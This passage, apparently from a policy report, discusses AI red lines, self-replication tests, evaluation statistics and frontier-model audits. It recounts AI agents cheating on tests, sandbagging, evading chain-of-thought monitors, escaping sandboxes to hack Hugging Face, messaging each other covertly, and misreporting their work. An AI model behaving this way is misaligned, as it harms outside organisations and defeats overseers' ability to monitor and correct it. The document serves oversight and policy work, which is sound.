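> 2. For the test, an independent examiner removes the model's safeguards and gives it a copy of its own weights. The model fails if, in any of 200 attempts, it takes over a computer that its instructions do not allow it to use and starts a working copy of itself, or of a model of similar ability, on that computer.
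> 3. A laboratory licensed by the regulator may build and study a model that fails, on computers with no connection to outside networks.
> 4. If a model fails, its developer must disconnect it from outside networks at once and inform the regulator within 24 hours. The developer must not release it until the regulator confirms in writing that a changed version has passed. The fine for a breach is up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

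The examiner gives the model its own weights because anyone who downloads an open-weight model, or steals a closed one, will have them too. The test then measures the harder and more dangerous step, taking over someone else's computer. This is strict on closed models, since one might fail the test even though it could never reach its own weights in practice. A government could instead let the examiner leave a closed model's safeguards on, but the rule would then be only as reliable as those safeguards.

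| Case | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud service starts extra copies of a chatbot at a busy time | Forbidden | Unclear whether a general setting counts as authorisation | Allowed |
| An agent breaks into a server and runs a copy of itself there | Forbidden, but nobody is liable | Developer liable if someone proves the ability | Release blocked beforehand, if the test reveals the ability |
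| A criminal orders a model to spread | Forbidden, but nobody is liable | Developer may escape because a human gave the order | Release blocked beforehand, on the same condition |
| A model installs a different, equally able model on a stolen server | Missed | Probably missed | Release blocked beforehand, on the same condition |
| Scientists study replication in a sealed laboratory | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed with a licence |

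The third version still has gaps. It doesn't cover models downloaded before the law took effect, developers abroad, or small developers whose models don't meet the legal definition of a frontier model. A model that recognises the test might also perform below its ability. The clause leaves out self-improvement, which the IDAIS scientists put in the same red line as copying. When engineers approve large numbers of changes that an AI system has written for its successor, it is hard to say when their approval becomes a formality, and a rule on self-improvement would need its own definition and test.

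### Precision and the number of signatures

Two texts on social scoring show that making a red line enforceable can mean covering fewer countries and prohibiting less. In 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a non-binding recommendation that calls for a ban on social scoring and mass surveillance. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act binds the EU's 27 member states and foreign companies that sell there. To make its ban enforceable, the drafters had to specify that a score is illegal only if it leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the original behaviour. A government that runs a social scoring scheme can sign the UNESCO text and claim that its scheme is something else, which would be much harder under Article 5.

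The comparison isn't quite fair to precise rules, because the EU can pass a law over some members' objections, whereas a treaty binds only the states that accept it. But vague wording makes agreement easier in other settings too. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that senior Chinese officials expressed enthusiasm when the IDAIS scientists presented their five lines to them. At that point, nobody had asked the officials to accept numerical thresholds for "substantially" or "serious".

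Vague wording doesn't guarantee signatures, though. The Paris Call commits its signatories only to standards that their own national authorities set or recognise, which asks little of them, yet it began with only six countries. In November a UN committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The resolution is mainly about access to the technology, and CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) attributes the Western resistance to the resolution's passages on sharing technology and preventing monopolies. States can refuse a text because of who proposed it or who would gain from it, and softer wording about risk won't remove those objections.

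Precise rules also go out of date. One of the Global Call's sample lines would forbid the uncontrolled release of AI agents that find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. This line is hard to apply because the same model might cross it this year but not next year, if defenders such as hospitals learn to patch faster. A fixed score on a named test is easier to apply, but it becomes outdated, and developers may train their models to score just below it. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a possible solution. It forbids using any toxic chemical as a weapon, and separately lists specific chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. Drafters of an AI rule could likewise put the prohibition in the main text and the test in an annex, which a technical body could revise without reopening the whole agreement. The body's members would then need protection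 from companies and governments that want easier tests.

### Why the rule has to state the consequence

AI companies have already tried setting their own thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Twenty organisations eventually signed. The commitments included a consequence, but each company chose its own threshold, judged whether a model had reached it, and remained free to rewrite the policy.

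Anthropic had earlier pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model's abilities. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and adopted a new policy built around published safety plans and risk reports. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It argues that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Critics say the company withdrew its promise when keeping it might have become expensive. The newsletter Transformer titled its article *The end of voluntary pauses*. Both readings can be true, and Anthropic's reason is a good argument for a rule that binds all developers at once.

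OpenAI's policy had a threshold called Critical, which for cyberattack roughly means a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. As the organisers of the Global Call quote it, the policy was to "halt further development" at that level until the company had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical and began releasing it two days later.

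The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. OpenAI argues that these restrictions keep the dangerous abilities away from attackers while letting others use the rest. A critic would answer that the Critical level was supposed to stop development but only delayed the release by weeks. It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI broke its rule, because the halt was to last until the company had specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI both wrote those safeguards and decided that they were sufficient.

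A law that banned the release of any Critical model would have kept Astra from defenders as well as attackers. A legislature that considers this too blunt can let the regulator approve a restricted release, provided the regulator publishes its reasons. In Astra's case the result might have been much the same, but the regulator would have made the decision instead of the developer.

Legal consequences can change too. The EU amendment that added new bans to the AI Act also postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. But the European Parliament and the member states had to agree to that change, after a public debate, whereas Anthropic could drop its pledge by publishing a new version of its policy.

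## Testing whether a model has crossed a red line

A legal penalty cannot be applied until someone shows that a particular model has crossed a red line. Examiners cannot observe a model's abilities directly, so they have to infer them from how it performs on tasks. They choose the tasks, the pass mark, the tools the model may use, the number of runs and the scoring rule, and each choice can change the verdict.

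### Turning an ability into tasks

Suppose a law forbids the release of any model that can break into a company's network without human help. An examiner could start by testing the necessary skills separately. One such test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that the Anthropic model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

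A real intruder has to link dozens of such steps across several machines, and a model might manage each step alone but fail to link them. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 runs. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed it in 6 of 10.

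The model already had access to the network when the simulation started. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. A law that refers only to "a company's network" does not specify which kind it means.

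AISI's next simulation, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Its computers have automatic protection, but there is still no security team. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

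Some abilities are too dangerous or too complicated to test as a whole. AISI splits self-replication into parts, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives results for 11 of its 20 replication tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60%.

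Splitting an ability in this way gives better evidence that a model lacks the ability than that it has it. AISI argues that a model that can't do all the parts probably can't replicate on its own, but does not claim that a model that can do them all could complete the whole sequence. The tests also simplify the real actions. Models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and keep access to them.

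An average success rate can hide this weakness. If the stages are independent, a model that succeeds 60% of the time at each of four stages gets through all four about 13% of the time. A model with success rates of 90%, 90%, 40% and 20% has the same average but gets through all four only about 6% of the time. A red line on replication should therefore set a pass mark for the hardest stage, or for the whole sequence, as the draft rule with 200 attempts does.

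### Setting the pass mark

The pass mark has to be below the level at which the ability becomes dangerous, because a model can become more capable after the test. Developers can improve it with further training, as the jump from three to six completed attacks shows. Users can also build scaffolds, which are programs that give a model tools and break its work into steps. On one programming benchmark in late 2024, AISI found that the best scaffolds raised the success rate by almost 40%.

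The size of the margin is largely a matter of judgement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists practical thresholds for unacceptable biological risk as a topic that needs research. Past trends give a rough guide. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models complete reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If danger begins with tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and a regulator tests a developer's newest model every five months, a pass mark of 20 hours leaves no room for error, because the next model could reach 40 hours before the next test. The two models that AISI tested after its February estimate improved faster than the trend.

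Partial progress can give an earlier warning than complete success. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones but completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, while the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22. Opus 4.6 would have passed a test that counted only completed attacks. A threshold of, say, 12 steps would have stopped Opus 4.6, one model earlier, but would have meant restricting a model that had not yet carried out a whole attack.

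Comparing the model with skilled people gives the pass mark a meaning outside the test. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, but nobody was timed on the whole attack to produce that figure. For its shorter hacking tasks, AISI timed experts on just over a third and relied on estimates for the rest. Other experts might also have been faster or slower.

If the red line concerns help for novices, the examiner needs an uplift study. In one such study, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used a frontier model as for those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Whether this is "substantial" help depends on how many people would succeed with the internet alone. If 2 in 100 would, about 9 in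 100 would succeed with the model, but if 20 in 100 would, about 54 in 100 would succeed with it. A legal limit should therefore state how many more people succeed, and the regulator has to remember that writing a feasible protocol is still some way from completing the experiment.

### Getting the model's best performance

A test of ability has to show what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Finding this out, which testers call elicitation, takes effort and money. They turn off the safeguards, give the model good tools and let it work for a long time. They usually measure this work in tokens, the short pieces of text that the model reads or writes.

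AISI limits its standard hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens to compare new models with old ones, but says this understates what the new ones can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time within the limit, and solved the sixth every time when the limit was removed. On The Last Ones, the limit was 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that point. A low limit is useful for tracking trends, but a developer could exploit it to get a dangerous model through a legal test.

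The *Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges other gaps. AISI often can't fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular task), and it doesn't always build a special scaffold. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling the Zero Energy result "a floor, not a ceiling". A law can narrow these gaps by requiring access to fine-tuning and a budget equal to what a serious attacker could spend. The budget doesn't have to be large. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168 and its length at 15.4 hours. Whatever the budget, examiners can't be sure they have found the best method, and someone may discover a better one after the release.

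### How many runs are enough

A model can fail a task on one run and solve it on the next, so a single run is weak evidence of what it can do. Even ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty. At 95% confidence, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from roughly 7% to 65%, and six in ten with anything from 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap so much that the newer version of Mythos Preview might not have been better at this attack at all. If the two versions were equally good, a gap of three or more successes in either direction would still occur about 26% of the time. Stronger evidence of improvement comes from a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which the first version could not complete and the newer one completed in 3 of 10 runs.

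Examiners can easily overrate a test in which the model never succeeds. If the model's true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance that it fails all *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model with a true success rate of 26% would still fail ten runs in a row about 5% of the time, so an examiner who sees no success in ten runs can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 26%. Lowering that bound to 10% takes 29 runs without a success, because 0.9^*n* first falls below 0.05 when *n* is 29.

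An attacker can also try again. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, unless someone notices the earlier ones. A 10% limit is therefore lenient where one success would be disastrous. The 200 attempts without a success in the draft replication rule would show that the rate is below about 1.5%.

A test that allows no successes will fail some safe models. A model with a true success rate of only 1% will succeed at least once in 29 runs about a quarter of the time. The examiner can fail fewer safe models by adding runs and allowing a few successes. Each row of the table gives 95% confidence that a passing model's true rate is below 10%.

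| Runs | Successes allowed | Chance that a model with a true rate of 1% passes | Chance that a model with a true rate of 5% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 75% | 23% |
| 46 | 1 | 92% | 32% |
| 61 | 2 | 98% | 41% |

The law or the examiner has to fix the number of runs in advance. Otherwise a developer whose model fails a test of 29 runs can ask for one of 46, then one of 61, and the real chance of passing a dangerous model rises above 5%.

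Many possible test results are neither a clear pass nor a clear fail, and the outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the limit is a 10% success rate and the test has 29 runs. If the developer has to show that the model is below the limit, a single success is enough to block the release. If the regulator has to show with the same confidence that the model is above the limit, it needs at least seven successes. One to six successes prove neither claim. The IDAIS scientists put the burden on developers, which is the better choice for an irreversible harm because wrongly passing a model would do much more harm than delaying it. For a harm that victims can repair, a legislature might reasonably put the burden on the regulator.

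Repeating a test does not correct an error that affects every run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that in Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. But a wrongly configured router had given both models more access to the internal systems than AISI intended. The runs are good evidence of what the models can do with that access, but adding more of them would not provide better evidence about an attack from outside. AISI plans to test both starting points separately. Similarly, 29 clean runs on one network provide little evidence about performance on a different one.

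### How the scoring rule can decide the verdict

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability on software tasks by its time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of ten hours succeeds half the time at tasks that take skilled people ten hours. In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). It caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. Cheating means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

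METR normally counts a run in which the model cheats as a failure. It also calculated the time horizon with those runs counted as successes, and with them left out. The verdicts in the table are based on a hypothetical law that forbids the release of any model with a time horizon above 40 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Verdict on the central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
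| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Pass |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fail |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks measure reliably | Fail |

Even with the most favourable figure, a developer who had to show that the whole interval lies below the limit would be a borderline case. If a regulator instead had to show that the whole interval lies above the limit, the middle figure would not be enough. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. That approach is sensible, but a court would find such a judgement harder to review than a score.

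How examiners should treat cheating depends on what the red line forbids. If the red line concerns the ability to do long research projects, a model that copied the answer has not shown that ability. But it might have been able to solve the task honestly, so scoring the run as a failure may underestimate the model. If the red line concerns hacking, breaking into a hidden part of the test comes close to the forbidden act, and an examiner who scores it as a failure discards the most relevant evidence. Excluding runs with cheating also loses evidence, and it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

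A rule should therefore specify how to score cheating before the test begins and require the examiner to publish the result under each scoring method. Where possible, the examiner should also close the loophole and run the task again. This takes time, and the model may find another loophole. The amount of cheating also depends on how the instructions are worded, so two honest examiners could report different rates.

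### How a test can mislead

Tests run out of tasks that are hard enough for new models. Only six tasks in AISI's standard hacking set take an expert eight hours or more, and the newer Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The set can show that such a model is very capable, but not how far its ability extends. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. If a legal test takes longer to replace than models take to outgrow it, it will soon give every new model the same result.

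METR has the same problem with its software tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of them useful, so for now people have to write the harder tests.

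Scores can also be too high. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that automatically scored tests favour clear-cut tasks over the messy work that people do. He cites data from OpenAI and Google suggesting that models manage much shorter tasks inside those companies than METR's chart implies. If he is right, the hypothetical 40-hour limit could stop a model that is much less useful in a real laboratory than its score suggests. His objection is weaker for hacking, because a real attack also has a clear-cut result, though a real network has defenders and the test may not.

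A model may also detect that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. It could then hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would in real use. AISI has shown that models can underperform subtly when told to. It also searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no cases of models doing this unprompted, although a few models detected the test and acted differently. That search predates the 2026 models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and adds that the older model was already highly aware, sometimes without saying so.

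Good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret if the model may have recognised the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. The improvement may be real, or GPT-6 Astra may have recognised the test. A score of 0% also depends on the number of runs. At 95% confidence, a model with no breaches in 10 runs could still have a true breach rate as high as 26%, compared with 1% after 300 runs.

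Examiners look for sandbagging mainly in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This record is becoming less informative. AISI expects that more capable models may solve harder problems with fewer written steps, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra evades this kind of monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train its models against the chain of thought, because a model punished for what it writes may learn to hide its intentions.

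Another method is to look for signs of deliberate underperformance in a model's internal activity. AISI trained small programs, called probes, to do this. The probes worked well on small models at every level of difficulty. On a larger model doing a more complex task with outside tools, both the probes and the programs that read the model's written reasoning became less accurate. One likely reason is that honest mistakes on hard tasks look much like deliberate ones. If a probe flags a model, that is a good reason to repeat the test with better elicitation, but it would be weak evidence for a fine.

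Examiners can also make the test look more like real use, but this can endanger people outside it. In August AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people outside their task. The agents had internet access so that they would have an attacker's usual tools. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before it resumed most of its work. Zero Energy ran with the internet off, which protects outsiders but may make it easier for a model to tell that the network is artificial.

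A regulator could refuse to count any clean run in which the model's output shows that it recognised the test. This rule would still miss models that recognise the test without mentioning it. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, and says it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks traditional pre-release testing cannot settle whether such a model has improved or is hiding its misbehaviour, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

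## Deciding what an audit examines and when

An auditor who suspects that a model hides its misbehaviour has to examine more than the model's answers, including how the developer trained it, what staff have seen it do and which systems it can reach. Much of what people call AI auditing does not go that far. A law that requires an audit therefore has to specify what the auditor examines, how much the developer must disclose, and when in the model's life the audit takes place.

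### Three kinds of audit

A model test, such as one of AISI's hacking simulations, measures what one model can do or tends to do. A compliance check compares what a company did with what it promised in its safety plan. An organisational audit covers the whole company, including its unreleased models, computer security and how its managers decide that something is safe enough.

Suppose a developer's plan says that no model goes on sale until the security team has approved it. Testers may find that a new model cannot break into a well-defended network. A compliance check can establish whether the security team approved the release and whether it had seen the test results first. Both results can be good even if engineers use a stronger, unreleased model every day, without filters and with access to the company's servers, because only an organisational audit would cover that use.

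In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues define an audit as "rigorous third-party verification" of a developer's safety and security claims, combined with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must also have deep, secure access to non-public information. Testing a chatbot through its public website is therefore an assessment, not an audit. Several co-authors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in more auditing.

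They want auditors to apply outside standards because a company's own claims may be trivial. A developer that promises only to think about safety before a release will pass any compliance check. However, they acknowledge that existing laws contain few substantive standards and generally require only that a company have some safety policy. A red line with a defined test would give auditors a firmer standard to measure against.

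Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole company to avoid what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor wrongly extends a correct finding about one part to the company as a whole. A developer's best-known product may be well controlled while a version for selected partners is not. The same model can become more dangerous when the developer adds a tool or relaxes a filter. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry it out when a program splits the work into innocent-looking steps. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the public service's safeguards. Auditors should therefore also check how the company uses its computing hardware, since unexplained use may point to an undisclosed training run.

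An examination this broad takes longer and exposes more trade secrets, and it is not always necessary. If a model fails a test for a forbidden ability, the regulator has enough evidence to block the release without knowing how the company is run. The regulator needs the wider examination when the model passes, because the test may have been weak or run on the wrong version of the model, or there may be a danger elsewhere in the company.

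### The four assurance levels

The public can rely more on an audit when the auditor had to take less on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this. An auditor with black-box access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access also reveals some of the model's inner workings, such as its written reasoning or the probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box access includes the weights. An auditor may also need other material, such as training data, logs, internal documents and a version of the model without safeguards.

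| Level | Duration | Main access | What can escape the auditor | Estimated cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; written reasoning; a few internal documents | Anything the company conceals; gaps between its documents and its practice | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
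| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; a version without safeguards; sample logs; computing records; past incidents; interviews across the company | Problems in parts that the auditor did not sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, ongoing | White-box access to all models; any system, decision or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | Deception sophisticated enough to corrupt the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
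| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus short-notice inspections, tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware | Unknown methods of evasion; chips that someone compromised before delivery | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the two highest levels were based on significant investment beginning soon after January 2026. An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that they had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. At AAL-3, the auditor could rule out undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. AAL-4 is meant to convince even a rival government that expects cheating.

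The levels measure the auditor's confidence in its conclusions, not the company's safety. An AAL-3 auditor could conclude with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor. A company could advertise its level as if it were a safety rating, so a law should require it to publish the auditor's conclusion along with the level.

In January 2026 the best outside assessments reached AAL-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, one of the first to do so was METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that its model would commit sabotage. Most evaluators had only the access any customer has. Those who saw a model before its launch rarely had it for more than a few weeks, and sometimes had only days for the whole assessment. Developers also updated models during a test or switched to weaker ones when their servers were busy, which could invalidate the results.

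Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They define the frontier by ability, as any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best, so a law based on training compute might cover different companies. They also make eight recommendations for building a system of audits:

- Companies, investors, insurers and philanthropists should pay for public reports on how many audits take place and how good they are.
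- Governments should set up a body that supervises the auditors.
- The evaluation profession should create a scheme to accredit them.
- Lawmakers and developers should protect auditors and researchers who test models in good faith.
- Governments should settle whether insurers may exclude harm from AI, and require cover from companies that sell AI to the state.
- Public buyers should require audits, especially in health and defence.
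- Governments, philanthropists and developers should fund the technology that the two highest levels need.
- The leading companies should run trials of those levels.

AAL-1 is a weak minimum standard for irreversible harm. Its auditors accept most of what the company tells them, and the authors admit that some other industries would not call it an audit. For a red line on biological weapons, a legislature has good reason to demand AAL-2 from the start. The scheme also mainly covers closed models. An audit of an open-weight model would have to finish before the weights are published, because nobody can recall them afterward.

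### When to audit

| Moment | What an auditor can examine | What a bad result can stop | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | The training plan, the isolation of the computers, the monitoring, and whether the scoring could reward cheating | An unsafe training run | The abilities and habits of a model that does not exist yet |
| Before internal deployment | The trained model, and the systems and staff it will work with | Harm from a model's use inside the company | Harm during training; later changes |
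| Before release | The finished model with its safeguards | Harm to the public and by criminals who use the product | Earlier harm; models that the company never releases |
| After a major change | The new version, tool or setting | Continued use of the changed system | Gradual changes; changes that the developer does not report |
| Continuously | Logs, alerts and use of computing power | Harm in progress, if somebody has the authority to intervene | Activity that the monitoring does not reach |

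Brundage and colleagues would base how often auditors examine something on how quickly it changes. Management and safety culture change slowly, so auditors could examine them once or twice a year. Each training run, release or serious incident would trigger a review, and automated monitoring would track settings that change from day to day. Each certificate would state the model version, safety settings and form of access it covers, and would lapse or be reviewed again after a material change.

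There is no agreement yet on how large a change to an AI system must be to require a new audit. If developers decide, they have an incentive to call a change minor. A law could list some changes that always require a new audit, such as further training, access to a new tool or the removal of a filter.

A full audit of every experimental version would also halt research, because a developer may produce dozens of them before settling on one. A more practical rule would require one check of the training and testing environment, and an audit before any model gets wide access to the developer's systems.

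### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The agents were looking for ways to pass a test they could not solve. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own cloud systems.

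There were warnings for weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Agents first left messages for one another during a training run in May, although they were supposed to work separately. Later that month, an OpenAI team noticed such messages, along with internet access the agents were not supposed to have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the company rebuilt the service that the agents had misused and resumed testing, but by 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and the break-in followed within days. OpenAI connected the break-in with its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

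OpenAI locked away the research model's weights, paused some training and put its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed the company.

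An audit triggered by public release would not have covered the research model, which had not been released. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, also took part in the incident on a smaller scale. METR had found in June that this model cheated unusually often, so testing a released model did give some warning. But METR's test could not have shown that OpenAI's isolation was faulty or that its staff had seen agents get round it in May. An AAL-2 auditor with access to incident records and staff interviews in June would have had a fair chance of finding those observations. A continuous auditor might have seen the alert on 27 June, but could have stopped the test only with the authority to overrule the staff on call.

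The outside investigation after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face shows why a company should not choose the scope of its own audit. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and the research organisation Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack, but not the missed warnings in May and June or the intrusion into OpenAI's cloud on 19 July.

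Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during pre-deployment testing. Agents in one of AISI's tests also acted against outsiders, so a law that requires more testing could cause more such incidents unless it also regulates the tests.

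### Making the audit itself safe

Auditors often have to switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. But a test with those instructions and software in place would not show what an attacker could do after removing them. The environment around the model therefore has to provide the protection during the test.

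Before the test, security specialists should try to break out of the environment, including through any service that several test computers share. No run should be able to leave messages for another. Someone also has to monitor the agents as they work. OpenAI believes its present monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but they were not running on these tests. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the company had improved the monitors after learning what to look for.

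An alert is of little use unless someone acts on it. On 20 September, an agent in another OpenAI training run got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then paused other training, tests and tool use for its most powerful models. A compliance check could establish whether the 30-minute rule applied to that alert and, if so, why nobody stopped the run sooner. In an outside audit, the auditor and the developer should each be able to stop a test, and restarting it should require both to agree.

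The tasks themselves can push agents into misconduct. The July test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Auditors can reduce the pressure by removing broken tasks and by not deducting marks when an agent reports that a task is impossible. They should also agree beforehand how quickly to warn anyone whose systems an agent reaches.

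### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 internal tests led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. According to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Mint adds that it was less likely to slacken on difficult work, so OpenAI had to weigh persistence, which had also been excessive in the July agents, against staying within limits.

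If OpenAI had tested the model only after launch, users would have given it access to their files and accounts before anyone discovered the problem. The case therefore supports testing before release, but it is weaker evidence that companies can be left to do the testing themselves. OpenAI designed the tests, set the standard and made the decision while several state attorneys general were taking an interest in the July incident. It might have decided differently under less scrutiny. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told reporters that the standard is particularly high for models released to users, and the research model behind the July attack never had to meet it.

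A company's tests can also produce different results from an outsider's. OpenAI's test suggested that GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within an authorised target. But when AISI simulated a different attack with OpenAI's cyber filters off, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The set-ups differed, so both results may be correct. An auditor who only repeated OpenAI's test would have reported an improvement, so auditors need to design some tests of their own.

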